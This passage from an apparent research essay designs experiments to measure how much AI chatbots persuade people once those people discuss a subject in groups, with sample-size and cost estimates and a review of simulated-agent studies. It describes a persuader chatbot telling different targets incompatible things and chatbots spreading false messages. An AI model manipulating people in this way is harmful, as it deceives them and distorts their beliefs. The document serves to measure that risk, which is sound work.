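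People who had talked to the chatbot mostly changed their opinions before the discussion, while the others mostly changed theirs during it. By the end, both groups had changed by about the same amount. A researcher who measured opinions only right after the chatbot conversation, as the standard test does, would have credited the chatbot with change that the discussion would have produced anyway. But this chatbot was instructed to stay neutral, so the study can't show what discussion does to the effect of a chatbot that tries to persuade. Li and colleagues did show that this kind of experiment can be run. They used Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform that Qian and Tsai (2025) built for live experiments that mix people and AI agents.

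### A test with four conditions

The same set-up could measure persuasion if the chatbot argued for a position and the researcher controlled what the people in each group had heard.

| Condition | Who talks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | Nobody; each target writes about the subject alone | d, the shift without talk |
| Untreated partners | One target and two people who got no message | s, and a when friends are unreached |
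| Same message | Three targets who were told the same thing | a when talk is like-minded |
| Different messages | Three targets whom one persuader told different things | a when targets can catch the persuader out |

Talking about a subject changes opinions even without a persuader, as the citizens in Colorado showed. The test therefore also needs people who haven't used the chatbot, some writing alone and others talking in groups of three. The people working alone write so that they have as much time to think as the people in groups.

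In the last condition, the researcher should read the transcripts as well as the ratings. Three people who were promised incompatible things may say only that the plan sounds good. The researcher could count how often anyone mentions what the chatbot told them, and check what happens to the ratings when somebody does.

The test could also give the persuader a record of all three conversations and a second chance to talk to each target after the discussion. A company that wants to know how dangerous its model could be should test it with those advantages.

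Groups make all this expensive. After three people have talked, their opinions resemble each other, so asking the third adds less information than asking a stranger. Statisticians express this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of the group and ρ is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between groups instead of within them. With groups of three and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, and a researcher needs 1,400 people to learn what 1,000 separate people would have told her. If every group ended in complete agreement, ρ would be 1 and three people would count as one.

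The design effect is larger in bigger groups, reaching 5.6 in a group of 24 at the same ρ. It can't be estimated from a single group per condition, which is the weakness of the tangram game in which Chen and colleagues mixed people with AI agents. Gaubert and colleagues likewise ran their all-human network once, with 200 people, and their mixed network once, but they ran the all-AI version 21 times. Final polarisation in the all-AI runs averaged 0.36, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.49, and the human network ended inside that range, at 0.45.

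Suppose that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the chatbot shifts isolated people by 12. A researcher would then need about 44 people with the message and 44 without for an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift. Testing whether talk removes a third of it, or 4 points, takes nine times as many people because the effect is a third of the size. Comparing two effects, each with its own error, doubles that number, and the design effect adds about 20 percent on average because only half of the people being compared have talked. As a rough estimate, the four-condition test therefore needs 44 × 9 × 2 × 1.2, or about 950 people in each condition.

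With both kinds of control, and three times as many people where only one in three gets the message, the whole test needs about 7,600. That is close to the 6,923 participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their contest between debaters and AI models. Some will drop out, and one who leaves spoils the conversation for two others. Li and colleagues lost a fifth of their recruits before the end, which suggests starting with about 9,500. At the $20 an hour they paid, for sessions of half an hour, that would cost around $95,000. (The standard deviation and the ρ are guesses, and a pilot study would replace them.)

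Detecting spillover may take far more people than that, because it is usually smaller than the direct effect. The Danish researchers had more than 27,000 housemates in their first experiment and still couldn't distinguish an effect of 0.66 points from zero.

A test that puts strangers in a chat room also can't show whether people would have raised the subject on their own, because the test sets up the conversation. Researchers could instead recruit pairs of friends or couples, let the chatbot talk to one or both, and send them home for a week without instructions. They would then learn how many pairs discussed the subject at all.

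### Waiting, and telling people the truth

Ratings taken right after the discussion are the easiest to collect and probably the least useful to anyone who wants to know about elections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI models' effect was gone ten months later. Effects don't always shrink so fast. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about fifty people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgments. On an index of movement in the chatbot's direction, they scored 0.087 immediately afterwards and 0.158 two weeks later. Their scores after a neutral conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two went from 0.107 to 0.128. The safer reading is that the effect lasted, though without the neutral conversation for comparison it would have seemed to nearly double.

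Waiting creates an ethical problem when the message is false. Researchers normally debrief participants afterwards, telling them what was untrue and why the study needed it. Debriefing on the first day would spoil the later measurement, but waiting a month leaves people believing something false in the meantime and perhaps repeating it. The people who hear it from them never agreed to be in the study and won't be debriefed.

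A made-up subject avoids most of this, because a participant who keeps a mistaken belief about it isn't harmed. The chatbot could argue about where a fictional town should build its library, or which of several invented charities deserves a bonus, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

The drawback of using an imaginary library is that nobody knows anything about it, whereas in ordinary life people mostly uncover lies through facts that somebody else has. To supply such facts, the researcher might give one person in some of the groups a surveyor's report that contradicts the chatbot, and see whether that person speaks up and whether the others listen. This would also test how much one informed friend protects a group, which she can't learn from ordinary groups because nobody knows in advance who is informed.

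### Could simulated people stand in?

AI agents that play the participants cost almost nothing, never drop out and need no debriefing. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), 200 agents stood in for people and 80 more argued against whatever the majority believed at the start. After 50 rounds, opinion had moved towards the 80 agents' position on all four subjects, but the pattern of change differed greatly between subjects. On feminism, for example, supporters mostly became neutral instead of changing sides. Running the same test with people would take 800 participants, even with only one group of 200 per subject.

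Some simulations start from human data. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports persuasion experiments with 171 people and describes an artificial target that splits each of the persuader's messages into separate claims, adjusts the probabilities in a network of connected beliefs, and writes a reply that fits the new values. A researcher can look up what this target believes after every message, which isn't possible with a person. However, it models someone alone with a persuader, so it would need other targets to talk to before it could be used to study persuasion in a group.

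Simulating those friends is difficult because the results depend on choices that have nothing to do with people. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) had language models argue with each other about climate change, and which model changed its position depended on which models were paired. Even the model assigned to persuade could be persuaded. In Gaubert and colleagues' all-AI networks, polarisation ended at 0.36 when the agents were told to pick the statement their group would probably agree with, and at 0.57 when they were told to give their own opinion. If one sentence in the instructions changes the outcome that much, a simulated test of persuasion could come out either way without anyone intending it.

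A discussion among copies of one model may also lack anyone with relevant local knowledge, such as a neighbour who knows the road budget. The copies have no reason to act ashamed of having been fooled, or to avoid politics with a brother-in-law, unless their instructions give them one.

Simulations are still a cheap way to find a badly worded message or confusing instructions before 7,600 people see them. Researchers could also run simulations alongside the human test and check whether they reproduce the results in all four conditions. A simulation that did so might give a first estimate for cases that are too expensive to stage, such as a town where one in five voters has talked to the same chatbot.
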